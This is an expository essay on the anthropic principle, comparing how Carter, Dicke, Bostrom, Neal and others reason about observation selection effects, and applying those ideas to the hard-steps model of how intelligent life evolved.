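# The Weak Anthropic Principle and Observation Selection Effects

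## What Carter's weak principle says and how it corrects an inference

The weak anthropic principle is a rule about evidence. People can only collect evidence about the universe from places where observers can live, so what they see comes from an unusual part of the universe. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect. The physicist Brandon Carter named the principle in a talk in Cracow in September 1973 and published it the following year. Scientists and philosophers have since applied it to the age of the universe, the origin of life and the prospects of human survival. They have also used its name for several ideas that Carter never held.

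The mistake that the principle guards against also turns up in everyday investigations. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, imagines a barn that is losing wheat. Theory A blames mice and theory B blames rats. The investigator finds them equally plausible at the outset, and that starting probability of one half each is the prior. The investigator then sets a trap and catches a mouse. The probability of this evidence if a given theory is true is the likelihood. Suppose that nine in ten of the animals in the barn are mice if A is true, and one in ten if B is true. The likelihoods are then 0.9 and 0.1. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, which is the probability of each theory after taking the evidence into account:

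posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

On these figures the mouse theory comes out nine times as probable as the rat theory.

But the trap is an ordinary mousetrap, which cannot hold a rat. Unless mice are very rare, the first animal in it will be a mouse whichever theory is true. Both likelihoods are close to 1 and their ratio is 1, so the odds stay even and the investigator has learned nothing about what eats the wheat.

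Carter writes p₀ for the probability that follows from a theory alone, and p_S for the probability of getting a result given how the observer came to look. The two are related by

p_S(X) = p₀(X | S)

where the bar means "given" and S stands for every condition that had to hold for the observation to take place. The likelihoods that belong in Bayes' theorem are the p_S ones. Experimenters already do this for their instruments. Carter's addition is that S must also include our own limitations as living organisms.

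*Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), Carter's published talk, is less technical and more polemical. He gave it at a meeting in Cracow marking 500 years since the birth of Copernicus, who taught astronomers not to assume without reason that we are at the centre of the universe. Carter thought this lesson was sound, but that Copernicus's successors had stretched it into a dogma that "our situation cannot be privileged in any sense". The dogma went furthest in the steady-state theory, which held that the universe looks much the same at all places and times. Carter opposed it with the general anthropic principle, that our observations "must be restricted by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers". The weak version applies this to our place and time in the universe, which must be "privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence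 as observers", and our inferences have to allow for that.

Carter presented the weak principle as a reaction against Copernican thinking. Roush (2003), in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles*, argues that the principle is an instance of that thinking, and this seems right. Copernicus explained part of the planets' apparent motion by the motion of the observer, and in applying the weak principle we likewise consider how much of what we see is due to our own position.

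### Life on our own planet

Under hypothesis A, life commonly arises on habitable planets; under hypothesis B, it almost never does. The evidence is that the one clearly habitable planet we have examined has life on it. If the probability of life on such a planet is one half under A and one in a billion under B, the uncorrected likelihoods favour A by 500 million to one. But the first planet we examine is bound to be our own, and we could not have arisen on a lifeless one. Once S includes that condition, the probability of our finding life here is 1 under both hypotheses, so the evidence does not change the odds between them. Carter credits the biologist Francis Crick with spotting the same error in 1981, under the name "the statistical fallacy".

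If astronomers chose a nearby habitable planet at random and found life there, the odds would shift toward A by the full factor of 500 million, because our own existence would not have guaranteed that result. If they found no life, the odds would shift away from A, but only by a factor of about two, since under A half of such planets are lifeless.

Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, rejects Carter's treatment of this case. Whitmire argues that anything we already know has probability 1, so if that were a reason to set its likelihood to 1, no known fact could support a theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. If a coin has landed heads three times, the right likelihoods for that result are those that applied before the tosses, which are 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads. With equal priors, the probability that the coin is fair drops to 1/9. Whitmire would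 treat life on Earth the same way, so the fact that it exists would favour A.

The coin is a poor analogy because someone would have been there to see tails, whereas nobody would have been on a lifeless Earth to observe it, which is why Carter assigns a probability of 1. Whitmire's analogy with human conception is better. If a couple's yearly chance of conceiving is 0.85 without contraception and 0.01 with it, their child can apparently infer, with probability 0.99 on equal priors, that they used none. The child could not have observed a failure to conceive, yet the inference looks reasonable. The main question is whether we may treat our own existence as something that might not have happened, and so as evidence for whatever made it more likely. Carter's formula does not settle this. Whitmire's further conclusion, that life is close to certain to arise on an Earth-like planet, is much weaker,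 because the calculation already gives that hypothesis a prior of about 1.

### Dirac, Dicke and the age of the universe

Carter came to the principle through a dispute in physics. Paul Dirac had noticed that two enormous and apparently unrelated numbers were about equal. The electric force between an electron and a proton exceeds the gravitational force between them by a factor of about 10³⁹. The age of the universe, which astronomers then put at two billion years, is also about 10³⁹ in atomic units of time (one unit is roughly the time light takes to cross an electron). In ordinary physics the force ratio is fixed while the age keeps growing, so the match could only be temporary. Dirac (1937), in *The Cosmological Constants*, proposed that the match is permanent, which requires gravity to weaken in inverse proportion to the age of the universe.

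The uncorrected likelihoods strongly favour Dirac's hypothesis. If gravity weakens as he proposed, the match holds at every date and has a likelihood of about 1. If gravity is constant, the match holds in only one era, and an observer placed at a random date would be very unlikely to see it.

Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, replied in 1961 that the time at which we live is not random. Our bodies need carbon and other elements heavier than helium, which stars make, so some stars must have burned out before we could exist. We also need a steady supply of energy, so other stars must still be burning. Observers like us can therefore expect to live only when the age of the universe is comparable to the lifetime of an ordinary star. The philosopher John Leslie's *Anthropic Prediction* gives a range of roughly 10⁸ to 10¹² years.

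*The Road to the Anthropic Principle* (Kragh, 2010) sets out the calculation that makes up the rest of Dicke's argument. A star's lifetime depends on the strength of gravity and, in atomic units, is about ħc/GM², where M is the mass of the proton, G the gravitational constant, c the speed of light and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. This quantity measures the weakness of gravity and is a slightly different form of Dirac's large force ratio. Anyone who lives while ordinary stars are burning will therefore find that the age of the universe roughly agrees with the weakness of gravity, even if gravity never changes. Dicke's two numbers, about 10³⁸ and 10⁴², differ by a factor of about 10,000, and physicists counted this as a coincidence only because numbers of that size could have differed by so much more.

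With Dicke's condition in S, the likelihood of the match is about 1 on both theories, so the match no longer favours Dirac's. This does not show that gravity is constant, but later work did so "rather conclusively", according to Carter's *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (2004). Dirac replied to Dicke, in a passage Kragh quotes, that habitable planets could last forever if gravity weakened, and said of the two theories, "I prefer the one that allows the possibility of endless life."

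Critics often object that Dicke considered only creatures like us, when stranger forms of life might exist at very different times. Carter has two replies. First, we know that our form of life depends on a star and a planet, so we can include that fact in S, and other creatures then make no difference to what we should expect to see. Second, we can treat the fact as evidence. If most observers live in some other way, our being star-and-planet creatures is equally improbable under Dirac's theory and the ordinary one, so the ratio is again about 1. A fact can go on either side of the conditioning bar, as long as it is included.

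There is a loose end here, and the philosopher of physics John Earman found it. Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, works with the total evidence, which includes the coincidence C, the existence of life like ours L, and background knowledge B. For any theory T,

P(C & L & B | T) = P(C | L & B & T) × P(L | B & T) × P(B | T)

Dicke's argument shows that the first factor on the right is about 1 for both theories. The odds stay the same only if the second factor, the probability that life exists at all, is also about the same for both. Earman thinks users of the weak principle tend to neglect this. They have argued, for instance, that the steady-state theory makes it surprising that the universe's expansion timescale is close to the age of a typical star. But a steady-state universe might also contain many more places fit for life, which could offset this disadvantage. Whitmire's disagreement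 with Carter also depends on this factor. In the chapter *Anthropic Principles* of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Nick Bostrom judges Carter's wording too weak for most of the cases that matter and proposes replacing it with a rule that one should reason as if one were a randomly sampled observer.

### The strong principle and other namesakes

Carter's 1974 paper also contains a strong anthropic principle, about the universe as a whole: the universe and its fundamental parameters, such as the strengths of its forces, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers within it" at some point. The "must" has caused much trouble, but it can be read modestly, as a deduction that because we exist, the parameters have values that permit observers. Carter used it this way to derive limits, for example that a universe which eventually collapses must last at least as long as a typical star.

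Such a deduction does not explain why the parameters have the values they do. In Earman's example, Harry's car plunges over a cliff, and he wakes up in a clean bed with no broken bones. He should not be surprised that he does not observe his own mangled body, since in that state he would observe nothing, but he still has every reason to wonder how he survived.

Dicke's argument avoids this difficulty because a single universe contains many different times and places, and observers appear only in some of them. The strong principle needs a similar variety among universes, since there is nothing to select from if ours is the only one. If many universes exist, with widely differing parameters, some will permit observers, and observers will see only those. Carter called such a collection a "world ensemble" and offered it "as a last resort, when no stronger physical argument is available".

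By 1983 Carter was no longer prepared to defend the strong principle as firmly as he thought the weak one deserved. A future unified theory might fix every parameter mathematically. Nobody knew whether other parameter values would exclude all observers or only observers like us. The strong principle also couldn't yield predictions without an ensemble of universes, which he considered "not particularly plausible". Many-universe theories have gained support since then, and Ellis (2011), in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, describes how developments in cosmology and string theory made them respectable. Ellis also considers the existence of such universes basically untestable, so Carter's caution still looks justified. Leslie points out that the distinction between the two principles is partly a matter of wording. If the other "universes"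 are distant regions of one vast space, the strong principle becomes the weak one on a larger scale.

Many readers know the weak principle as the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler define it in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). They say that the values of the quantities we observe are restricted by the requirements that there be "sites where carbon-based life can evolve" and that the universe be old enough for such life to have evolved already. Carter's principle covers observers of any kind, but theirs makes a factual claim about what observers are made of, so an observer without carbon chemistry would be a counterexample. Bostrom notes in *Anthropic Principles* that they nevertheless call it a tautology. Their strong principle, that the universe must have properties which allow life to develop at some stage, is close to Carter's wording. But they suggest readings of it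 in which the universe was designed to produce observers or observers bring the universe into being. Neither these readings nor their "final" principle, that intelligent information-processing must arise and will then never die out, describes a selection effect.

### The charge of tautology

If the weak principle is only the claim that observers find themselves where observers can exist, it is true by definition. Earman writes that it is "hard to find anything stronger than a tautology" in the standard formulations, and the physicist Heinz Pagels complained that the principle "never predicts anything".

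Leslie accepts that the principle is a tautology but denies that this makes it useless. If three groups of five tigers went into a thicket and only fourteen tigers came out, it is wise to stay away from the thicket. Inferring the danger from the two counts requires the tautology that three fives make fifteen, even though the tautology does not cause a tiger to be there.

Dicke's argument relies on three facts of astrophysics: the elements in our bodies came from earlier stars, a star's lifetime depends in a particular way on the strength of gravity, and the universe changes as it ages. Any of these might have been false, and the last would be false in a steady-state universe. According to Earman, the method's real content is the physics that raises the likelihood to about 1, and this fairly describes what Dicke achieved.

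The argument about life on Earth also has empirical premises. One is that we have not yet examined a second habitable planet. Another, easier to overlook, is that the universe is large enough for life to arise somewhere even if hypothesis B is true. *Anthropic Principles* cites the astrophysicist Michael Hart's estimate that the chance of a self-replicating strand of DNA forming by accident is 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. In an infinite universe with infinitely many Earth-like planets, this would still happen somewhere, and whoever evolved there would see life on their own planet. In a small universe it would almost certainly never happen, and by Earman's reasoning our existence would then be strong evidence that life starts easily.

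## Bostrom's extension: reasoning as a randomly sampled observer

An infinite universe would contain every other improbable thing besides life, which creates a problem for evidence of all kinds. A black hole emits particles at random, so there is a tiny chance that they will form a human brain in the state of someone who has just read a dial. A cloud of gas could also produce one if its molecules happened to collide in the right way. In *Anthropic Principles*, Bostrom calls such beings "freak observers". If the universe contains infinitely many black holes, any possible human observation has probability 1 of being made by some observer.

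Bostrom's example is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, which has a temperature of about 2.7 K. Suppose theory T₁ gives the temperature as 2.7 K, theory T₂ gives it as 3.1 K, and the universe is infinite on both. If T₂ is true, most astronomers measure 3.1 K, but somewhere a chance-formed brain experiences measuring 2.7 K. The statement "someone observes 2.7 K" therefore has probability 1 on both theories, so the measurement cannot favour T₁. By the same reasoning, observation could not settle any empirical question. Astronomers do know the temperature, so the reasoning must contain a mistake.

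Carter's weak principle cannot repair the reasoning, because it rules out only observations from places where no observer could exist, and a chance-formed observer could exist almost anywhere. The problem would also arise without black holes. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) points out that experiments sometimes mislead for ordinary reasons, so in a large enough universe some observer will have misleading evidence on any question.

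### The self-sampling assumption

Bostrom's solution, in the chapter *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, starts with a more careful statement of the evidence. We know that we ourselves observe 2.7 K, which is more than knowing that someone does. T₂ guarantees that someone will see 2.7 K, but it does not guarantee that we will. To put a number on this, Bostrom proposes the self-sampling assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. The likelihood then becomes a fraction:

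P(we observe 2.7 K | T) = the expected share of observers in our reference class who observe 2.7 K if T is true

Suppose the reference class is everyone who measures the radiation, and that on T₂ one in a billion of them gets 2.7 K by mistake. The probability that a randomly sampled member measures 2.7 K is then close to 1 on T₁ and one in a billion on T₂, so the measurement favours T₁ by about a billion to one.

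A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to Bostrom's rule that the more specific statement of the evidence should prevail, but its example does not damage the rule. In the example, a demographer who reads that three named film stars died last week can estimate the death rate of film stars from the number three, and the names seem to add nothing. But any three named stars are also more likely to die in a given week if the death rate is high, so the fuller statement supports the same conclusion.

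The weak principle is a special case of SSA. A randomly sampled observer never comes from a region without observers, so the probability of finding ourselves in one is zero. Unlike Carter's wording, SSA also gives us expectations about which inhabited region we are in. Bostrom (2005) imagines a theory with 100 universes, of which 90 are lifeless, nine contain a million observers each and one contains a billion. Carter's principle excludes the 90 lifeless ones. Under SSA, we should also expect, with a probability of over 99%, to be in the universe with a billion observers.

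This extra content matters in physics. In 1895 Ludwig Boltzmann tried to explain why entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, is so low today and keeps rising. He suggested that the universe as a whole is in a state of maximum disorder, in which orderly regions occasionally form by chance. Observers need order, so they exist only in these regions. The explanation satisfies the weak principle, but small orderly regions form so much more often than large ones that most observers would live in small ones. Under SSA, we should therefore expect to see little more order than we need to exist if Boltzmann was right. We see order as far as our telescopes reach, which is extremely unlikely on his theory.

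Bostrom also defends SSA with a simpler case, in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. The world is a dungeon with one prisoner in each of 100 cells. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and every prisoner knows this. If you are one of the prisoners, it seems right to be 90% confident that your cell is blue. If every prisoner bets on blue, 90 of them win. The answer is the same whether a lottery assigned the cells or the prisoners have always been in them, so SSA does not require that anything literally picked you at random.

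### A coin toss with two answers

The dungeon case is easy because the number of observers is fixed. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides how many people will ever exist. If it lands heads, a machine creates 10 people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, the machine creates 1,000 people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How probable is heads?

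Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, the likelihood of this finding is 1 if the coin landed heads and 10/1,000, or 1/100, if it landed tails. Bayes' theorem gives

P(heads | rooms 1 to 10) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds a step before this one. It treats the fact that you exist as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, and weights each hypothesis by their number. Before you look at your room number, the probability of heads is therefore 10/(10 + 1,000), or 1/101, and the probability of tails is 100/101. The room number then has the same likelihoods as before:

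P(heads | rooms 1 to 10) = (1/101 × 1) / (1/101 × 1 + 100/101 × 1/100) = 1/2

The two shifts cancel exactly. Much of SIA's appeal comes from this cancellation, because it also removes the Doomsday argument. That argument infers from our early place in the order of human births that humanity will probably die out soon. SIA also answers the question Carter's formula left open, by treating our existence as evidence.

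### What each assumption costs

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two equally plausible candidates. On T₁ the universe contains 200 billion observers, and on T₂ it contains 200 trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because T₂ has a thousand times as many observers and is therefore a thousand times more probable. If they ran the experiment anyway, with an error rate of one in a hundred, and the result favoured T₁, the philosopher would still give odds of about ten to one on T₂. Nobody in the thought experiment has information like a room number that would cancel the shift towards T₂. The problem is worse if a hypothesis implies an infinite population, since SIA then raises any prior above zero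 for it to a posterior of 1. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with Bostrom that no rule of reasoning should settle the size of the universe in this way.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) also describes a conflict between SIA and observation: SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, but astronomers have found no other civilisation. This argument overstates the problem. Together, SIA and SSA give a hypothesis more weight the more observers it predicts with evidence matching ours, and observers who can see their neighbours do not count. SIA may therefore favour a huge universe of isolated civilisations over a crowded one.

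SSA faces a difficulty because it does not specify which reference class to use. If your class in the coin toss contained only the people in rooms 1 to 10, the likelihood would be 1 on both outcomes and the probability of heads would be 1/2, not 100/101. Bostrom can easily exclude some things, such as a rock in a room, because you could never be in doubt about whether you were the rock. He is less sure about a gifted chimpanzee, a Neanderthal, a superintelligent computer or a person who has never thought about the problem. The choice matters a great deal when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, but not when they all imply the same number. For example, if polar bears occupied ten of the blue cells in the dungeon, a human prisoner would put the probability of blue at 80/90 whether or not the class included the bears.

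Including every observer who will ever live also leads to a strange result. In another of Bostrom's stories, Adam and Eve know that if Eve becomes pregnant, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. If she became pregnant, they would be the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable for a random sample, so she almost certainly will not. The calculation is the same one that gave 100/101 in the coin toss, with billions in place of 1,000. Bostrom accepts the serpent's mathematics but thinks it would be irrational to follow the advice.

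### Observer-moments and the Observation Equation

In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom avoids this problem by sampling observer-moments, which are brief time-segments of an observer's life, instead of whole observers. This takes into account that you know something about which part of your life you are in, as well as who you are. In his final theory, each observer-moment should reason as if it were a random sample from the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another should always think it 2/3 probable that he is in the first. More importantly, different observer-moments, even in the same life, may have different reference classes.

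Bostrom shows the effect with a case called Incubator. A machine tosses a fair coin in an empty world. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one observer with a black beard and one with a white beard, in separate rooms. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates only the black-bearded one. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the light on and a mirror. Each hour of each life counts as one observer-moment, so heads produces four and tails produces two. If you see that your beard is black, what is the probability of heads?

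The Observation Equation gives the answer for any choice of reference class:

P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P_α(w_σ) / |Ω_α ∩ Ω(w_σ)|, summed over every σ in Ω_h ∩ Ω_e

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the observer-moment that is doing the reasoning, and P_α is its probability function.
- h is the hypothesis and e is the evidence.
- Ω_h and Ω_e are the classes of possible observer-moments for which h and e are true, and σ stands for each observer-moment that is in both.
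- w_σ is the possible world that contains σ, and Ω(w_σ) is the class of all observer-moments in that world.
- Ω_α is α's reference class, ∩ means the overlap of two classes, and the vertical bars count its members.
- γ is a constant that makes the probabilities of the rival hypotheses add up to 1.

The equation divides each world's prior probability equally among its observer-moments in the reference class, then adds up the shares of the observer-moments that fit both the evidence and the hypothesis. Without the division, worlds with more observers would get more weight, which would reintroduce SIA.

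If all observer-moments are in one class, the share for the observer-moment of seeing a black beard is each world's prior probability of 1/2 divided by the number of observer-moments in that world. This gives 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 in the heads world and 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 in the tails world. Their sum, γ, is 3/8, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If the observer-moments after seeing a black beard form their own class, the share is 1/2 ÷ 1 in each world and the probability of heads is 1/2. Adam and Eve can avoid the serpent's conclusion in the same way, by leaving their descendants out of their reference class.

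An obvious objection to the answer of 1/2 is that the observer, while still in the dark, can work out that a black beard would make the probability of heads 1/3. Ordinary Bayesian updating then requires that figure once the light comes on and shows a black beard. Bostrom replies that the observer no longer knows "I am now in the dark hour", so the later evidence is not simply the earlier evidence plus a beard colour. He claims only that this makes 1/2 permissible. But the observer expected the hour to pass, and it is hard to see why its passing should cancel the evidence of the beard colour.

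The reference class cannot be arbitrarily narrow. If it contained only observer-moments with exactly our evidence, every member would see 2.7 K on both theories of the background radiation, and the original problem would return. A workable class must therefore be wider than that, and narrower than the class of all observer-moments if we want to reject the serpent's advice. Bostrom suspects that no rule determines which class to choose within these limits, and he compares the choice to that of a prior, on which reasonable people can also differ.

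The equation also fails when a reference class has infinitely many members, because it would have to divide by infinity. This is a problem for a theory that was motivated by infinite universes. Bostrom suggests counting observer-moments within a finite region of space and letting the region grow without limit. This works if observers are spread evenly enough, but he also describes worlds in which the proportions never converge.

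### A test of rigour

Since the choice of reference class is partly open, Bostrom asks how much each application depends on it. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied* he proposes that an argument is sounder the fewer assumptions it requires about the class. The inference to 2.7 K requires very little, only a class slightly wider than the narrowest possible one, and the objection to Boltzmann requires about as little. Arguments about the evolution of intelligence require somewhat more, for instance that species which evolved faster or slower than ours are no less likely to produce observers in our class. The serpent's argument and the Doomsday argument require a class that includes people of the distant future, whose minds and concerns may be very unlike ours, so anyone who prefers a narrower class can reject them.

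The test is useful for comparing arguments, but it requires us to judge beforehand which classes are reasonable, and Bostrom doubts the widest class because he dislikes its results. Neal also rejects the comparison between choosing a reference class and choosing a prior, because only a prior expresses a belief about the world. He argues that the choice of reference class should therefore not affect our conclusions about facts.

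### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal proposes to do without SSA, SIA and reference classes. He argues that you should instead consider everything you know, down to the most trivial memory, and ask how likely each hypothesis makes the existence of someone with exactly those memories. In the coin toss, let ε be the tiny probability that any one person has your memories. Before you see your room number, the probability that such a person exists is about 10ε if the coin landed heads and 1,000ε if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/101. Once your memories include a room between 1 and 10, only ten people could have them on either outcome, so both likelihoods are about 10ε and the probability of heads returns to 1/2. SSA and SIA together give the same answers.

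Neal's argument against narrow reference classes uses pairs of companions. Suppose there are two types of observer, X and Y. On theory A there are 10 of each, and on theory B there are 10 Xs and 1,000 Ys. Each X has a Y as a companion, and the remaining Ys have none. An X is certain to have a companion on either theory, so having one does not change the odds. A Y is certain to have one on theory A but has only a 1 in 100 chance on theory B, so having one favours A by 100 to 1. Two companions who have shared all their information will therefore disagree by a factor of 100 if each applies SSA with only its own type as the reference class. They agree if they use a common class or add SIA. This is a serious problem for a theory that lets reference classes vary. Bostrom allows for some rational disagreement, but here neither companion knows anything relevant that the other does not.

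Neal's method has drawbacks too. It lets you infer the temperature of the background radiation only if the universe is small enough that it probably doesn't contain a duplicate of your memories. In a larger universe, someone has those memories whichever theory of the temperature is true, so they again provide no evidence about it. Neal mostly sets such universes aside because he thinks extreme thought experiments often produce spurious paradoxes, but this leaves out the case Bostrom set out to solve. Neal also accepts the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning when the two theories differ only in how densely observers fill a universe of the same size. If the theories differ in the size of the universe, he thinks no clear conclusion follows.

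In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) find this bias towards large populations unacceptable. They multiply Neal's probability that someone with your memories exists by the probability that a random draw from the reference class would select that person. For the presumptuous philosopher's theories, the product is Nε × 1/N, where N is the number of observers, so N cancels out. In the coin toss, the product is 10ε × 1/10 for heads and 10ε × 1/1,000 for tails, which gives SSA's answer of 100/101 for heads.

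Treating an observer as a random draw again requires a reference class, but Brewer and colleagues argue that this causes no problem as long as the class is large enough for the question. Their example is a woman who knows only that she was born in Wales and wants to compare its population with that of the United States. Widening her reference class to the whole United Kingdom and North America changes the formula, but only by adding a factor that concerns a different question, because the Welsh share of everyone in that class is the United Kingdom's share multiplied by the Welsh share of the United Kingdom.

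This does not work for the coin toss. Suppose that a million other people exist outside the rooms however the coin lands. If the reference class includes them, the likelihood of being in rooms 1 to 10 is 10/1,000,010 for heads and 10/1,001,000 for tails, and the probability of heads drops from 100/101 to barely above 1/2. Including them multiplies each likelihood by the share of all people who are in the rooms, and that share depends on the coin. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that such dependence can matter and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

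Other critics question whether observers need a special rule. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* argues that Bostrom's method does not connect with ordinary selection effects in statistics, and that it must either confront the problem of consciousness or become redundant. Brewer and colleagues, by contrast, apply the same reasoning to a rock, with a reference class of the objects it can represent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *The tyranny of the objective*, thinks that Bostrom and many others wrongly treat facts about the world as the normal case and facts about our own position in it as an addition with special rules. He holds that all ordinary evidence is about our own position, because our senses tell us how things are here and now. Schwarz expects this starting point to help with the puzzles but does not claim that it solves them, and he quotes with approval the 2022 verdict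 of Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell that "all the precise theories we know of face very serious objections".

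## How improbable intelligence was, and what that says about building AI

The choice between SSA and SIA affects how often we should think intelligent life evolves. If we reason as Carter did about life on Earth, our existence alone cannot show that it evolves often. But Carter argued in 1983 that the date of our appearance suggests civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

### Two unrelated timescales

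Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth. The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years, which Carter took as the time available. The two periods differ by a factor of only two or three, though nothing obvious connects them. Evolution is slow because living things are complex, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak. Carter thought this coincidence much more significant than Dirac's.

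Biologists cannot calculate how long evolution would typically take to produce intelligence on a planet like ours if nothing cut it short. Carter instead considers how that time might compare with the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years. If it is much shorter, most civilisations should appear while their star is young, and ours did not. If it is much longer, most planets never produce a civilisation before their star fails. The few that do will probably produce one late, because doing so very early would take even more luck. This would fit our own appearance well into the Sun's life.

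A typical time of about 10 billion years would also fit the evidence, and Carter sets it aside only because of his prior. Since we know so little about evolution's speed, he thinks the typical time could have almost any order of magnitude. If the prior is spread evenly over the powers of ten from 10⁵ to 10²⁵ years, only a twentieth of it falls between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ years, and three quarters falls above that range. A biologist with good independent reasons to expect a few billion years could therefore reject Carter's conclusion.

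### Counting the hard steps

Carter also used the date to estimate how many hard steps our evolution included. A hard step is a necessary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the period T for which the planet stays habitable. If a step has a small, constant chance λ of happening each year, the chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt. For n such steps the chance is roughly (λt)ⁿ. We can only find ourselves on a planet where every step happened within T, so we divide by the chance of that:

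P(all n steps by t | all n steps by T) = (λt)ⁿ / (λT)ⁿ = (t/T)ⁿ

The difficulty of the steps, λ, cancels out, even if the steps differ in difficulty or must happen in a fixed order. On average, the last of the n steps comes at nT/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Cancer follows a similar pattern, and *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) puts the usual number of hard mutations at six or seven.

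The economist Robin Hanson explained the cancellation with an example about picking locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who open all five in time. In one such success, the three longest times were 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. In successful attempts, the two easy locks take roughly their usual times, but the three hard ones all take about as long as each other. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that the same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average. We can therefore use the timing of evolution to help estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

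With t = 4 billion years and T = 10 billion years, the chance of intelligence appearing as early as it did is 0.40 for one hard step, 0.16 for two and 0.06 for three. Carter concluded that there were probably only one or two, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. This surprised him, because the fossil record had seemed to show dozens of difficult advances, such as the placenta. His best guess was that most were unnecessary, and that civilisation could just as well have arisen among egg-laying animals. He considered another explanation, that Earth would become uninhabitable long before the Sun burned out.

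Climate research has since supported that explanation. The Sun brightens as it ages. On a warmer Earth, rocks may react faster with carbon dioxide and remove so much of it from the air that plants starve. Otherwise, the heat eventually kills the plants. From the 1990s on, most estimates put the end of plant life about a billion years away. With t = 4.5 and T = 5.6 billion years, even seven hard steps give a chance of about 22%, close to the 21% that Hanson calculated. Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

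The estimated number of steps has recently fallen again. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, divide the time before the last step by the time left after it. This gives a rough count of the steps because the ratio of the average times is n, the number of steps. With a past of 4.4 billion years, a future of 1 billion years gives four or five steps, but their longest estimate of 1.86 billion gives only 2.4. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and found upper limits between 1.35 and 1.87 billion years, depending on how rocks respond to warming and how little carbon dioxide plants can tolerate. Those limits imply between 2.4 and 3.3 steps.

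The table gives the chance of intelligence appearing as early as it did under each estimate of the habitable period.

| Hard steps | 4 of 10 billion years | 4.5 of 5.6 billion years | 4.4 of 6.3 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Even with the longer future, the evidence does not rule out seven steps. A small number of steps would not mean that intelligence is common either, since a single step can be improbable enough to leave us alone in the galaxy.

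### Did the environment set the pace?

Carter rejected the possibility that intelligence typically evolves quickly because he could not think of a reason why we would then have arrived so late. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that we had to wait for oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. Animals and complex cells needed less oxygen, but they too had to wait for it. Each transition may therefore have come fairly quickly once the environment allowed it.

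Supporters of hard steps often point to transitions that seem to have happened only once, such as the origins of life, complex cells and animals. Mills and colleagues reply that an event can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out. Plants and algae inherited their photosynthetic structures from an ancient merger with bacteria. Biologists long considered this merger unique, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures independently about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three such species, and if these had died out in the distant past, nobody would have known of a second case. The first success may also prevent others. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

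Mills and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) do not claim to have refuted Carter. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to have been predictable, and they accept that if it was a fluke, it would count as a hard step. Their alternative also leaves part of Carter's coincidence unexplained, since there is no obvious reason why oxygen should take about as long to build up on a planet as the star takes to make the planet uninhabitable.

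In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any particular transition might have waited for the environment. He objects that the major transitions came at roughly equal intervals, each about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern on average, because step m of n is expected at mT/(n + 1). Mills and colleagues themselves find that the gaps between their five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three.

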